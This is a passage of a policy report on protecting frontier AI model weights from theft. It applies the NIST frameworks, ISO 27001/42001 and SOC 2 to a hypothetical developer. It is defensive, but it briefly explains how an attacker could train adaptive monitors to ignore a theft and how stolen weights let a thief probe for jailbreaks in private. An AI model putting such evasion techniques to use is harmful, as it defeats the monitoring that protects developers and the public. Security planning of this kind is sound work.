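The Identify function begins with inventories of hardware, software, data and suppliers' services. Weights are hard to classify because they are both a data file and the core of the product. Megas and colleagues list AI models with software and systems, but a backup of the same model might be listed in the data inventory. If two teams keep these inventories, each may assume the other has recorded a copy.

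Larkmoor lists all its weights in the data inventory. For each copy, it records the location, model version, bytes per weight, who can read the file, and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). It also records a deletion date. Training snapshots pile up because nobody is responsible for removing them, and deleting them is one of the easiest ways to protect against theft.

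The inventory also rates how sensitive each asset is. In the draft, Megas and colleagues write that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can reach while running. This rule is sensible for a hospital, whose model might reveal patient records, but it could mislead a frontier developer. Larkmoor trained its model largely on public text, so the rule would give the weights a low rating, even though they cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could help someone break into computers. A developer should treat the rule as a minimum and raise the rating according to what a thief could do with the model.

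Another subcategory, ID.AM-03, calls for a map of authorised network traffic. Megas and colleagues suggest separating traffic by whether it comes from people, automated processes, AI tools or outside sources. Larkmoor's weights only need to move from the training cluster to storage, from storage to the servers that run the model, and to backup, so any other movement is a mistake or a theft.

The rest of Identify covers risk assessment and improvement. Larkmoor already has its threat model for risk assessment. Improvement includes learning from tests and keeping an incident plan.

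### Access, encryption and monitoring

Subcategory PR.AA-05 of the Protect function includes least privilege, which means people and programs get only the permissions their work requires. An engineer who runs the service customers use must be able to start the model but does not need to read or copy the weights file. The subcategory also includes separation of duties, so that no one can approve their own request for access.

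Megas and colleagues recommend giving AI systems their own identities and credentials. If an AI agent uses an engineer's account, the logs record its actions under the engineer's name, and an investigator can't tell which of them opened a file.

CSF 2.0 has separate subcategories for data at rest (on a disk or backup), in transit (moving across a network) and in use (loaded into memory for processing). Encryption is a mature way to protect data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because the processor has to work with the unencrypted numbers. A developer that says its weights are "encrypted" may mean only that they are encrypted on disk.

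Backups of model weights help a company recover from damage, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Megas and colleagues recommend protected, regularly tested backups of validated model versions, in case someone corrupts the model. Larkmoor keeps two backups in different cities and guards them as strictly as the original. If a fire destroyed every copy, the company could retrain the model at great expense, but it could not get a stolen copy back.

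Stealing model weights leaves the original file in place, so the framework's Detect function depends on noticing that someone has read or copied it. The framework's five monitoring subcategories cover networks, physical surroundings, staff activity, outside service providers, and computers. Megas and colleagues recommend tracking AI systems' traffic separately and watching for unexpected file writes and API calls, which may indicate exfiltration.

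They also see a role for AI in monitoring, but warn that an attacker could mislead detection models that keep learning from daily activity. The attacker could set off the alarm repeatedly without doing anything harmful until the model learned to treat that behaviour as a false alarm, then use the same behaviour for a real theft. Larkmoor can avoid this by using fixed rules for traffic leaving the weight servers, where there is little legitimate activity for a model to learn from.

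### Planning for the day the weights are stolen

Most companies' response plans deal with ransomware or outages and aim mainly to restore service. Copying the weights may not interrupt service at all, so a developer needs a separate plan for weight theft, which it writes under Identify (ID.IM-04) and carries out under Respond.

Larkmoor starts with how quickly the weights could be stolen. Over a ten-gigabit connection, the full file takes about 27 minutes to transfer, and the compressed copy takes half that. If an alert takes five minutes to appear, an engineer takes 15 minutes to log in, and finding an executive to approve a shutdown takes another ten, the response takes 30 minutes and the full file is already gone. The plan therefore lets the monitoring software cut the connection automatically, and the owner of the weights agrees in advance to accept some false alarms. Stopping a transfer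 partway is still useful because a thief with half the file has a model with much of its network missing.

The team then isolates the affected servers and cancels any credentials the thief may have used. It saves each machine's logs and memory before anyone wipes or rebuilds it. Investigators may also need older records. OpenAI's investigation of the hidden recorder used about a month of camera footage, which would not have been possible if the company had deleted recordings after a week. The team also needs a way to communicate outside the company's systems. Cathedral's agents reached internal Slack messages at Anthropic, and a thief with similar access could read the team's messages during the response.

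People outside the company may instead discover a theft, as happened with the LLaMA leak. If a stranger claims to have the weights, Larkmoor can ask for a short stretch of numbers from the file and compare them with its own copies. A match would confirm the claim and could also show which version leaked, because research copies and compressed copies contain different numbers. Larkmoor can then check the inventory to see who had access to that version.

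Next the team works out what the thief can do by checking whether the copy is complete and whether the thief also took the encryption key and the code that runs the model. The answers determine how urgent the warnings are. An encrypted file may be useless without its key, but a complete, readable copy of a model that is good at hacking is a danger even to people with no connection to Larkmoor.

The plan lists whom to tell, with names and numbers:

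- law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which may be able to trace the copy or may know of similar thefts
- regulators, within whatever deadline the law sets
- the cloud company and other suppliers, whose systems may have been the way in
- other frontier developers, which the same group may attack next
- makers of critical software, if the model can find flaws in it

Software makers have the most to do. Larkmoor could give them immediate access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws before the thief finds them, much as Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. This works only if Larkmoor has prepared the accounts and agreements beforehand.

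Finally, Larkmoor has to defend its live service against a thief who can search for jailbreaks in private. It tightens the classifiers, which the thief cannot practise on, and moves customers to a model with different weights when one is ready. It can also ask websites to remove public copies, which would hinder casual users but not the original thief.

Larkmoor rehearses the plan twice a year. In one exercise, a trusted employee tries to send out a two-terabyte file of random numbers, and the company measures how much escapes before the connection closes.

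### Why Recover fits badly

Security staff usually divide their aims into confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (authorised people can use it). The framework's Recover function is mostly about integrity and availability, since its stated purpose is to restore the assets and operations that an incident affected.

Megas and colleagues describe recovery measures for AI systems in order of increasing difficulty. An organisation may restore data from a backup, update its software or change credentials. It may have to return to an older version of the system or, in the worst cases, retrain the model. These measures help if someone has damaged the model, but they don't remove a stolen copy from the thief's possession.

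Parts of the Recover function are still useful. An intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change them, so Larkmoor has to check the hashes of its backups before restoring from them (RC.RP-03). RC.RP-04 covers how an organisation operates after an incident, so Larkmoor can use it to decide how it will work once a rival or a hostile state has its model. Two more subcategories cover communication with partners and the public.

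The end of recovery from a theft is also hard to define, although RC.RP-06 calls for criteria. Larkmoor closes the technical incident once it has blocked the route the thief used and warned everyone on the list. It keeps watching for signs of the stolen copy until a freely available model is equally capable.

For the confidentiality of weights, almost all the value comes from Protect, Detect and the first minutes of Respond, because recovery can do so little. A developer should therefore favor these functions in its budget, whereas a company that protects an online shop can reasonably give up some prevention for a faster recovery.

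### Larkmoor's profile

A full profile would cover all 106 subcategories. These are eight rows from Larkmoor's.

| Subcategory | Current state | Target | Gap | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02: roles and authorities | Research and security share responsibility | One executive can block any transfer of weights | Nobody can overrule research | Board appoints an owner | Board minutes; a record of refused requests |
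| GV.SC-05: supplier contracts | Standard cloud contract | Named technicians only; incidents reported within 24 hours | No control over who enters the room | Renegotiate, or move the weights out | Signed contract; entry logs |
| ID.AM-07: data inventory | Hand-kept list of release copies | Every file that contains weights | Snapshots and research copies missing | Scan storage weekly; delete unneeded copies | Scan results matched to the list |
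| PR.AA-05: access permissions | 40 people can read the weights, and their agents inherit the permission | 12 people, each needing a second person's approval; no agents | 28 people and all agents | Remove permissions; give agents their own accounts | Access list taken from the system; a failed test attempt |
| PR.DS-10: data in use | Weights readable in GPU memory | Memory encrypted on every server | Older servers lack the feature | Replace servers, rented site first | Signed proof from the hardware |
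| DE.CM-01: network monitoring | Staff review large transfers each morning | Alert within one minute | A thief has all night | Write fixed rules for the weight servers | Alert times from surprise tests |
| RS.MI-01: containment | An executive approves each shutdown | Automatic cut-off | Approval takes longer than a theft | Authorise and install the cut-off | Amount of dummy data that escaped |
| ID.IM-04: response plans | Plan covers ransomware and outages | Separate plan for stolen weights | No contact list or criteria | Write it and rehearse twice a year | Exercise reports and corrections |

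Larkmoor can make some of these changes within days, but others will take years. It can remove 28 people's access in a week. This cuts the annual chance that at least one person with access helps a thief from about 4% to about 1.2%, using the illustrative risk of one in a thousand per person per year. Replacing the servers may take two years, so Larkmoor orders the hardware now and puts the newest servers where it has least control over the building.

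The evidence column makes the profile useful to an outsider. A policy that limits access to 12 people shows what managers intended. A list exported from the access system shows who could read the file that day, and a failed attempt by someone outside that group shows that the system enforces the rule. Larkmoor has mostly chosen evidence of the last two kinds.

The rows of this table come from the framework, but Larkmoor had to set the targets itself. It started from SL4 and worked out what each outcome would require against an attacker of that level. A developer that didn't choose an attacker to defend against could copy its current state into the target column and report no gaps.

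### What the draft profile for AI adds

Megas and colleagues organise their advice into three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, including their data and supply chains. Defend covers using AI for security work, such as sorting alerts, and the risks of relying on it. Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing phishing messages or automate several stages of a break-in. All three could apply to a single theft of model weights, if the thief uses AI agents to attack a model that other AI agents are guarding.

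Each subcategory gets a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational) in each focus area. Megas and colleagues warn that foundational does not mean unimportant, and that the ranking is subjective. Under Secure, 23 of the 106 subcategories have high priority: six in Govern, six in Identify, seven in Protect, two each in Detect and Respond, and none in Recover.

Several of these suit weights well, including access permissions, data at rest, data in use, logging and the map of network traffic. But physical access, monitoring of the physical environment, the hardware inventory and incident response plans all have the lowest of the three ranks under Secure. That order is wrong for a frontier developer, because seven of RAND's 38 routes to the weights involve physical access, and one of Larkmoor's worst gaps is that it has no plan for responding to theft.

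The reason seems to be the intended reader. The examples under Secure include restaurants that forecast demand, insurers that set premiums, and power companies that balance loads. AI changes little about locks and cameras for these organisations, so the draft often just says that standard practices apply. The audience also includes organisations that develop AI, but the draft does not discuss the theft of model weights. It focuses mainly on poisoned training data, manipulated inputs, leaks of sensitive data and unpredictable behaviour. Larkmoor can use the advice on agents and suppliers, and should set its own priorities for the rest, which the draft explicitly allows.

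### The draft's status and its new name

The document is still a preliminary draft. NIST released it on December 16, 2025, took comments until January 30, 2026, and planned to publish a fuller "initial public draft" during 2026. It held a workshop in January and three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". A developer that builds its programme around the current priorities should expect them to change.

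"Cyber AI Profile" and "Cyber SI Profile" are the same project, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". NIST does not explain the change, but it almost certainly follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers agencies' websites and reports and defines the new term by the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The new name therefore does not narrow the profile to unusually powerful systems. The December draft keeps its original title, so it helps to search for both names.

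Participants in the January workshop mostly made requests rather than decisions. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes as governance, the profile's stability over time, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, consistent terms, and opportunities to use AI in defence. Participants also offered ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance and for aids such as use cases. A use case about a developer protecting its own weights would fill the draft's largest gap for companies like Larkmoor.

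### From outcomes to controls

NIST also has a more detailed catalogue of security controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, written mainly for federal systems. Its controls describe measures that help achieve the results stated in the CSF subcategories. Megas and colleagues list the matching controls for each subcategory, and some are close to what a weights owner needs. The controls listed for threats include PM-12, an insider threat programme, and those for physical access include PE-19, which covers information leaked through electromagnetic signals from equipment.

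Other useful measures are optional additions to the basic controls. AC-3, on enforcing access rules, has an addition that requires two people to approve an action, called dual authorisation. SC-7, on protecting a network's boundary, has one for preventing exfiltration and testing those defences. A developer that reads only the names of the basic controls could miss both additions.

NIST is also preparing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular situations. The use cases in the December draft are adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, and using single or multiple AI agents. The overlays were still in development then, and Megas and colleagues record that NIST updated the January workshop on them. These use cases suit organisations that adopt or adapt a model, so Larkmoor has to select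 controls for its own weights from the full catalogue, using SL4 as its guide.

### How far a developer can rely on the framework

The framework's main practical benefit is a shared vocabulary. Larkmoor's security staff, its cloud company and a regulator can all refer to PR.AA-05 and mean the same thing, and many security professionals already know the codes. The framework's list of outcomes is also broad enough to expose neglected areas. Without it, a team of engineers would probably have improved encryption and access controls long before writing a list of people to contact if the weights were stolen.

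The framework is much less useful for showing that weights are secure. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that neither CSF 2.0 nor the AI draft gives specific instructions for reaching the outcomes. A developer could encrypt its disks, leave the key on the same server, and record that it protects data at rest, although this would hardly delay a competent criminal. A developer that kept the key in dedicated hardware that two people must unlock could record the same thing.

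Scores can mislead in the same way. A developer that achieves 100 of the 106 outcomes scores 94%, but a thief needs only one way in, and any of the six unmet outcomes may provide it. A regulator would learn more from the target and evidence for a few critical subcategories than from the overall score.

CSF 2.0 is also voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A law or contract can require a company to use the framework, but the company normally writes its own profile and judges its own progress. A customer or regulator who sees Larkmoor's profile has to trust it or check the evidence. If they want a certificate from an independent auditor, Larkmoor needs ISO 27001, for which it can reuse much of the same evidence.

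## Applying ISO 27001 to model weights

ISO 27001 is the international standard for running an information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to manage its security. The current edition dates from 2022. Unlike the CSF, it sets requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, and an independent auditor can certify that a company meets them. As the consultancy GRC Solutions points out, those clauses don't specify individual controls, which are listed for reference in Annex A. The company chooses its own controls and which part of the business the system covers, so a certificate may cover a developer's weights thoroughly or not at all.

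### From scope to correction

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* lists the clauses in order, and a company can do the work in roughly the same order.

Larkmoor starts by setting the scope of its information security management system (clause 4.3). It adopts its security team's proposal, which covers every system, site and member of staff involved in creating, storing, copying or running the weights. The sales team had proposed "the Larkmoor API and the systems that support it", because customers ask about the API. The standard permits either scope, but the sales team's leaves out the training cluster and the researchers' altered copies. Larkmoor also records where its own responsibility ends and the cloud company's begins.

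Next, in the risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the company writes down its criteria for accepting a risk, identifies how its information could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, names an owner for each risk, and estimates likelihood and consequences. The company can choose its own scoring method. Larkmoor scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and treats any risk that scores 8 or more. An administrator copying the weights scores 2 × 5 = 10, and a lost laptop with no weights on it scores 4 × 2 = 8, so Larkmoor treats both. But if the team thinks theft by a foreign state is unlikely, that risk scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is below the threshold. Larkmoor therefore adds a rule that any risk with a consequence of 5 goes to the executive who owns the weights, whatever its likelihood.

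For each risk, the company then chooses a treatment (clause 6.1.3). It can reduce the risk with controls, avoid it by stopping the activity, share it with someone else, or accept it. Larkmoor can easily avoid the risk from surplus copies of the weights by deleting them. Insurance, a common way to share risk, works poorly here because a payout covers some lost business but the thief still has the model. The risk's owner must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

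The company compares the controls it has chosen with Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked any necessary ones. It records the result in the Statement of Applicability, which lists every necessary control, why it is needed and whether it is in place. The statement also gives the reason for leaving out any Annex A control. Larkmoor leaves out control 8.30, on outsourced development, because no outside firm writes its software.

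Larkmoor then runs the controls and keeps records of them. Clause 9 requires internal audits by people who don't audit their own work, and regular reviews by top management. Clause 10 requires the company to correct failures and deal with their causes. Suppose an internal auditor finds a copy of the weights on an unlisted research server. Larkmoor deletes the copy, but also has to find out how it got there. It learns that the researchers' copying script doesn't add new files to the inventory, so it changes the script and searches for other copies the script has made.

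### The 93 controls in Annex A

The 2022 edition has 93 controls, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. Most of the reduction came from merging 56 old controls into 24. Eleven controls are new.

| Theme | Controls | New in 2022 | Examples that matter for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | 3 | Asset inventory, segregation of duties, supplier agreements, cloud services, incident planning |
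| People | 8 | 0 | Screening, confidentiality agreements, remote working, duties after leaving |
| Physical | 14 | 1 | Entry controls, physical security monitoring, secure disposal of equipment |
| Technological | 34 | 7 | Privileged access, network segregation, encryption, deletion, leakage prevention, monitoring |

Several of the controls added in the 2022 edition of ISO 27001 suit model weights well, including those on cloud services, physical monitoring, deletion and data leakage. A developer still using a checklist based on the 2013 edition would miss them.

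A company could earn a certificate without using any of Annex A's controls. It may design its own or take them from any source, according to a note in the rules for certification auditors, quoted in IsecT's commentary *ISO/IEC 27006-1* (2025). A company could also apply all 93 Annex A controls and still have weak protection, because the controls, like CSF outcomes, can be met strictly or loosely.

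### Eight lines from Larkmoor's Statement of Applicability

These lines show how Larkmoor turns general controls into rules for its weights. Its full document also gives the reason for each control and its current status.

| Control | Form for weights | Evidence an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Nobody can approve their own request to read the weights, and the staff who maintain the approval software cannot request access | Requests with two names on them; a failed attempt at self-approval |
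| 5.20 Security in supplier agreements | The cloud contract names the technicians who may enter the server room and requires the supplier to report incidents within 24 hours and destroy old disks | Signed contract; entry logs matched to the named technicians; disk destruction records |
| 6.1 Screening | Identity, employment and conflict-of-interest checks, as far as the law allows, before anyone joins the 12 people with access; repeated every two years | A dated check for each person on the access list |
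| 7.4 Physical security monitoring | Cameras and door sensors cover every room that holds weights; footage is available for 90 days | Footage from a day the auditor picks; records of how guards dealt with alarms |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | Administrator rights on the weight servers expire after an hour; AI agents cannot hold them | A list exported from the system during the audit; logs of expired sessions |
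| 8.10 Information deletion | Every training snapshot and research copy has a deletion date | Weekly storage scans compared with the inventory; deletion logs |
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Software automatically cuts off unapproved transfers from the weight servers | Alert times and the amount of dummy data that escaped in the last exercise |
| 8.22 Segregation of networks | The weight servers have their own network, with routes only for training, serving and backup | Firewall rules; a failed connection from an office computer |

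Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten security controls that could fill lines like these. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which fits control 8.2. Technical restrictions stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which fits 8.12. Employees' devices can run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance. Annex A covers software installation in general terms (8.19) but doesn't call for a list of approved programs.

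Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, while extending them to cover risks specific to model weights. A company can align its programme with a standard without having an auditor check every part of it, and the extensions may fall outside the audits. The programme is meant to stop most non-state attackers, so even complete alignment wouldn't show that it could stop a state.

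Larkmoor adds its own extra controls to the Statement of Applicability. One, taken from RAND's work on weights, limits how much data can leave the weight servers in a day. Listing it there gives the certification auditor a reason to ask about it. According to Watkins (2024), in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, the current audit rules allow certificates to refer to control sets from outside Annex A, but certificates must not imply that the company conforms to those sources. Larkmoor therefore can't use its ISO certificate to claim that it meets SL4.

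### The certification cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors from a certification body read the scope, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, visit sites and examine records to see whether the system works as the documents describe. A serious failure, such as never having held an internal audit, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For smaller failures, the company needs a correction plan that the auditors accept.

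A certificate lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a shorter surveillance audit and at the end of the cycle for a renewal audit, as Salesforce's *ISO 27001* explains. Larkmoor should expect them to look at different controls each year. Watkins, a co-editor of the audit rules, notes that auditors consider internal audits, management reviews and whether controls are effective across the whole cycle.

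Accreditation matters because anyone can print a certificate. National bodies such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States check that certifiers are competent and independent. For example, a certifier can't carry out its client's internal audits. According to ANSI, certifiers with ANAB accreditation had to move all their clients to the 2024 audit rules by March 31, 2026. A certificate can also become invalid before it expires. *ISO Business Policy*, from the certifier Schellman, explains that its clients have no valid certificate during a suspension and that Schellman's public directory shows their current status. A regulator should check the certifier's directory instead of relying on a badge on the developer's website.

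The certificate also identifies the Statement of Applicability that the auditors examined. IsecT criticises this rule because it hinders updates when a company finds a new risk or wants to add a control. This is a nuisance for a developer whose attackers improve every few months. Larkmoor partly avoids the problem by putting the general control in the statement and the exact limits in a separate internal document, so it can tighten a limit without changing the statement.

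### Certificates whose scope leaves out research

Companies tend to certify products because customers usually want assurance about the service they are buying, and because a narrower scope means fewer people, systems and sites to audit. But an unreleased model, which is worth the most to a thief, isn't yet part of any product, so the certification may not cover it.

OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers the management system for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, according to its *Trust Portal* and *Security & privacy*. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, also lists Codex and versions of ChatGPT for teachers and healthcare. Neither list includes research clusters or training systems. The certificate's scope presumably includes copies of the weights on servers that answer API requests, but probably not training snapshots or unreleased models. OpenAI may protect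 those just as well or better, but a certificate with this scope doesn't show that it does.

Anthropic lists ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports on a support page about its commercial products. The page doesn't give their scopes and directs readers to the company's trust portal for copies. A regulator would need the ISO 27001 certificate to find out whether it covers research systems.

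Google has broad ISO 27001 certification, but a regulator can infer very little from that about the weights of an unreleased Gemini model. A certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2024), since expired, listed more than 100 Google data centres and recorded all 93 Annex A controls as in scope. But it limited the certification to enterprise customers and "selected production infrastructure", and it did not mention model training. Google also has separate certificates for separate businesses, including one from EY CertifyPoint (2025) that covers advertising products, again only for enterprise customers. In July 2026, Google Cloud listed its compliance by service, including Gemini Enterprise and Gemini Code Assist.

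A certification scope can be worded more broadly. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Microsoft covers Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". This does not necessarily include the training of Microsoft's own models, but an AI developer could write a similar scope that names its training and research systems.

Some security listings involve no certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) shows a questionnaire for the company's assistant Grok, in which providers answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about their controls. These answers are useful for comparing suppliers, but they are self-reported.

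### Counting only the developer's losses

Even if the scope includes every copy of the weights, they can be poorly protected if the company sets bad criteria for accepting risk. Suppose Larkmoor's finance team had set the criteria. It estimates a 2% annual chance that a foreign state steals the weights. An intelligence service would probably use the model quietly rather than sell it, so the team expects a theft to cost Larkmoor only $100 million in lost business. That makes the expected loss $2 million a year. New servers that would prevent the theft cost $20 million and last five years, over which the expected loss is only $10 million, so the team recommends accepting the risk.

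The calculation leaves out losses to anyone other than Larkmoor. If the thieves used the model to break into hospitals and banks and caused $5 billion of damage, that would add $100 million a year to the expected loss, and the servers would clearly be worth buying. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the damage precisely, but the decision depends far more on whether Larkmoor counts other people's losses than on the exact numbers.

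An auditor might not object to the finance team's version, because ISO 27001 requires a company to set criteria and apply them consistently but lets it decide what level of risk is acceptable. Clause 4.2 offers a way to correct this, since it requires the company to identify interested parties and their requirements. Larkmoor lists governments, the makers of critical software and the public as interested parties, along with its customers and investors. It then scores the consequences of a theft by the harm to all of them.

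### What the auditors test

Certification auditors mainly check that the management system works. According to IsecT, they take only a passing interest in the risks and controls, and largely assume that a company with a conforming system manages its risks diligently. This is somewhat too dismissive. Watkins points out that the audit rules include a table of controls that auditors might check by testing a system or inspecting it in person, with examples of the evidence to look for. A good auditor will make such checks as well as read policies.

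But testing whether a control is in place doesn't show whether a skilled attacker can get past it. Suppose Larkmoor's staff make 600 requests a year to use the weights, and an auditor checks 25 of them for a second person's approval. If five of the 600 lacked that approval, the sample would have only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Even if all 600 had a second approval, the records cover only requests made through the approval software. An intruder who reads the file through a forgotten maintenance account never makes a request, so the sample can't include the theft.

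Certifiers are open about this limit. EY CertifyPoint's certificate for Google says that such assessments rely on samples and that the document isn't meant to give "any form of assurance on the performance" of the company. A certificate is still useful evidence that someone is responsible for the risks, keeps records and corrects known failures. These practices make old accounts and forgotten copies less likely.

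Larkmoor fills part of the gap by hiring testers to try to steal a file of random numbers from the weight servers. It gives their report to its internal auditors, who check whether the company has fixed each weakness. The certification auditor can then see the results and the fixes. The test is much harder than anything the certificate requires, but the ISO process makes Larkmoor less likely to ignore the report.

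### What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 add

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar procedure to an AI management system, which covers how an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. Anthropic (2025) announced in January that Schellman had certified it under the standard. Anthropic described policies for ethical and secure development, testing to check that systems behave as intended, information for users, and clear responsibilities.

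ISO 42001's most useful addition for weights is the AI impact assessment, in which the organisation must consider the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society. A company working only from ISO 27001 might consider just its own losses. Larkmoor includes theft in this assessment and uses the results to set its ISO 27001 risk criteria, so it doesn't have to repeat the work for two auditors.

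ISO 42001 adds much less to the defences. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. A developer can manage its models' fairness and reliability well and still leave the weights on a poorly protected server. OpenAI's ISO 42001 system covers its consumer and business "products and models", which sounds broader than its ISO 27001 scope. But the two standards deal with different subjects, so a regulator shouldn't take "models" to mean that an auditor has examined how the company protects its weights.

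SOC 2 is an American audit report in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months or a year. OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 and includes all the criteria except processing integrity.

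A regulator can learn more from a Type 2 report than from an ISO certificate, because the report describes the auditor's tests and any failures. But the report's scope has the same weakness, since the company describes the system the auditor will examine. A Texas state document, *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (TX-RAMP, 2026), describes Claude for Enterprise as hosted in Anthropic's "production environment", which has had a SOC 2 Type 2 assessment. A production environment serves customers and may not include the computers that train the next model.

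### Using the same evidence for CSF and ISO 27001

Much of the evidence behind Larkmoor's CSF profile also works for ISO 27001. A draft guide published in March (NIST, 2026) describes how to reuse it and gives the example of a company that already uses CSF 2.0 and wants to add ISO 27001. The company starts from its current profile and exports a table from NIST's online reference tool that matches CSF outcomes with parts of the ISO standard. It then identifies which requirements it already meets, which it doesn't, where any conflict, and what it would cost to close the gaps.

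Larkmoor's table looks like this in part:

| Evidence | CSF outcome | ISO 27001 control or clause |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes that give one executive authority over the weights | GV.RR-02 | Clause 5.3; control 5.2 |
| Signed cloud contract and entry logs | GV.SC-05 | Controls 5.20 and 7.2 |
| Storage scan matched to the list of copies | ID.AM-07 | Controls 5.9 and 8.10 |
| Exported access list and a failed test attempt | PR.AA-05 | Controls 5.3, 8.2 and 8.3 |
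| Alert times from surprise tests | DE.CM-01 | Controls 8.16 and 8.20 |
| Reports from rehearsals of the theft plan | ID.IM-04 | Control 5.24 |

Each row points to one stored record, which has an owner, a date and the name of the system it came from. When the access list changes, Larkmoor exports it once and updates both programmes. It also notes the ISO scope next to each record, because evidence from the API servers can't show that a control works on the research cluster.

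Matching ISO 27001 controls to CSF outcomes requires human judgement. NIST doesn't check whether mappings from outside organisations are correct, as its *CSF 2.0 Informative References* (2024) explains, though it does put each one out for public comment. For its *ISO 27001:2022 vs NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, The Art of Service, which sells compliance tools, examined 291 possible matches and rejected 174. It concluded that ISO 27001 provides evidence for 73 of the 106 CSF outcomes, leaving 33 that need separate evidence. Another reviewer could reasonably accept different matches. A match also means only that two requirements concern the same subject. In The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, DE.CM-01 corresponds to controls 8.16 and 8.20, but either a daily check of network traffic or a one-minute alarm could serve as evidence for all three.

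Some ISO evidence has no close counterpart in a CSF profile. Larkmoor needs a formal scope, a Statement of Applicability, internal audit reports and records of management reviews before it can apply for a certificate. These take time to produce, because an auditor will want to see that the system has run and that managers have acted on the findings.

A developer that has just begun to protect its weights should usually start with the CSF. It is free, needs no outside auditor, and can expose the worst gaps within weeks. ISO 27001 makes more sense once basic controls exist and a customer, insurer or regulator wants independent confirmation. It also makes more sense when managers keep postponing repairs and need a fixed audit schedule. A developer whose API is already certified should extend the certificate's scope to its training and research systems before paying for certification to another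 standard.

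## Controls on the weights themselves

A developer can satisfy both the CSF and ISO 27001 without deciding how many people may read the weights or how fast data may leave the servers that hold them. Those decisions matter more for weights than for most company data, because weights are slow to copy and few people need to read them. In February 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls it uses for the weights of its more capable models. The table lists them in a rough order of adoption and adds likely costs, which Anthropic doesn't give.

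| Anthropic's control | What it stops | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves access to weights | One dishonest employee or one stolen account acting alone | Waiting for an approver, including at night |
| Staff devices run only pre-approved software | Malware, however it arrives | Engineers wait for reviews of new tools |
| Staff log in with hardware security keys | Fake login pages | Buying and replacing keys |
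| Only approved company devices can log in | Logins from a thief's computer or an employee's own | No work on personal devices |
| Privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Long use of a stolen session | Interruptions |
| Sensitive systems accept requests only from approved network locations | Stolen credentials used from outside | Remote staff must connect through the company |
| Separate networks for systems of different sensitivity | Moving from an office system to the weights | More equipment, and harder sharing of data |
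| No weights in cloud storage outside the company's perimeter | Copying to an outside account | Less freedom to move files |
| Limits on outgoing data rates | Fast bulk copying | Slow transfers of legitimate results |
| Central logs with automatic alerts | Thefts that nobody notices | Staff to investigate false alarms |

Two cheaper steps should come before any of these: deleting surplus copies and removing access that nobody needs.

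### Fewer copies and fewer people

For SL2, RAND recommends that developers keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either block stray copies or regularly search their networks for them. At SL3, developers keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, on dedicated machines, and researchers can't make another copy themselves. Setting up a new data centre still requires a full copy, so several people must approve each such copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

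RAND also caps the number of people with each type of access to the weights at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Larkmoor's target of 12 people is below all three caps.

Those 12 people don't need standing access, meaning permission that works at any hour. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access as part of a security drive that began in April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If Larkmoor's 12 people had standing access, their accounts could reach the weights for a total of about 105,000 hours a year. If each of the company's 600 yearly requests instead opened access for two hours, the total would be 1,200 hours, and a stolen password would usually give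 a thief no access to the weights.

The main drawback is inconvenience to researchers, who can't go back to an old training snapshot once they delete it. Larkmoor therefore lets them keep one if they give a reason and a new deletion date.

### Using the weights without reading them

RAND describes three kinds of interface that let people use model weights but make the weights hard to copy. At SL3, all access to the weights must go through at least one of these interfaces.

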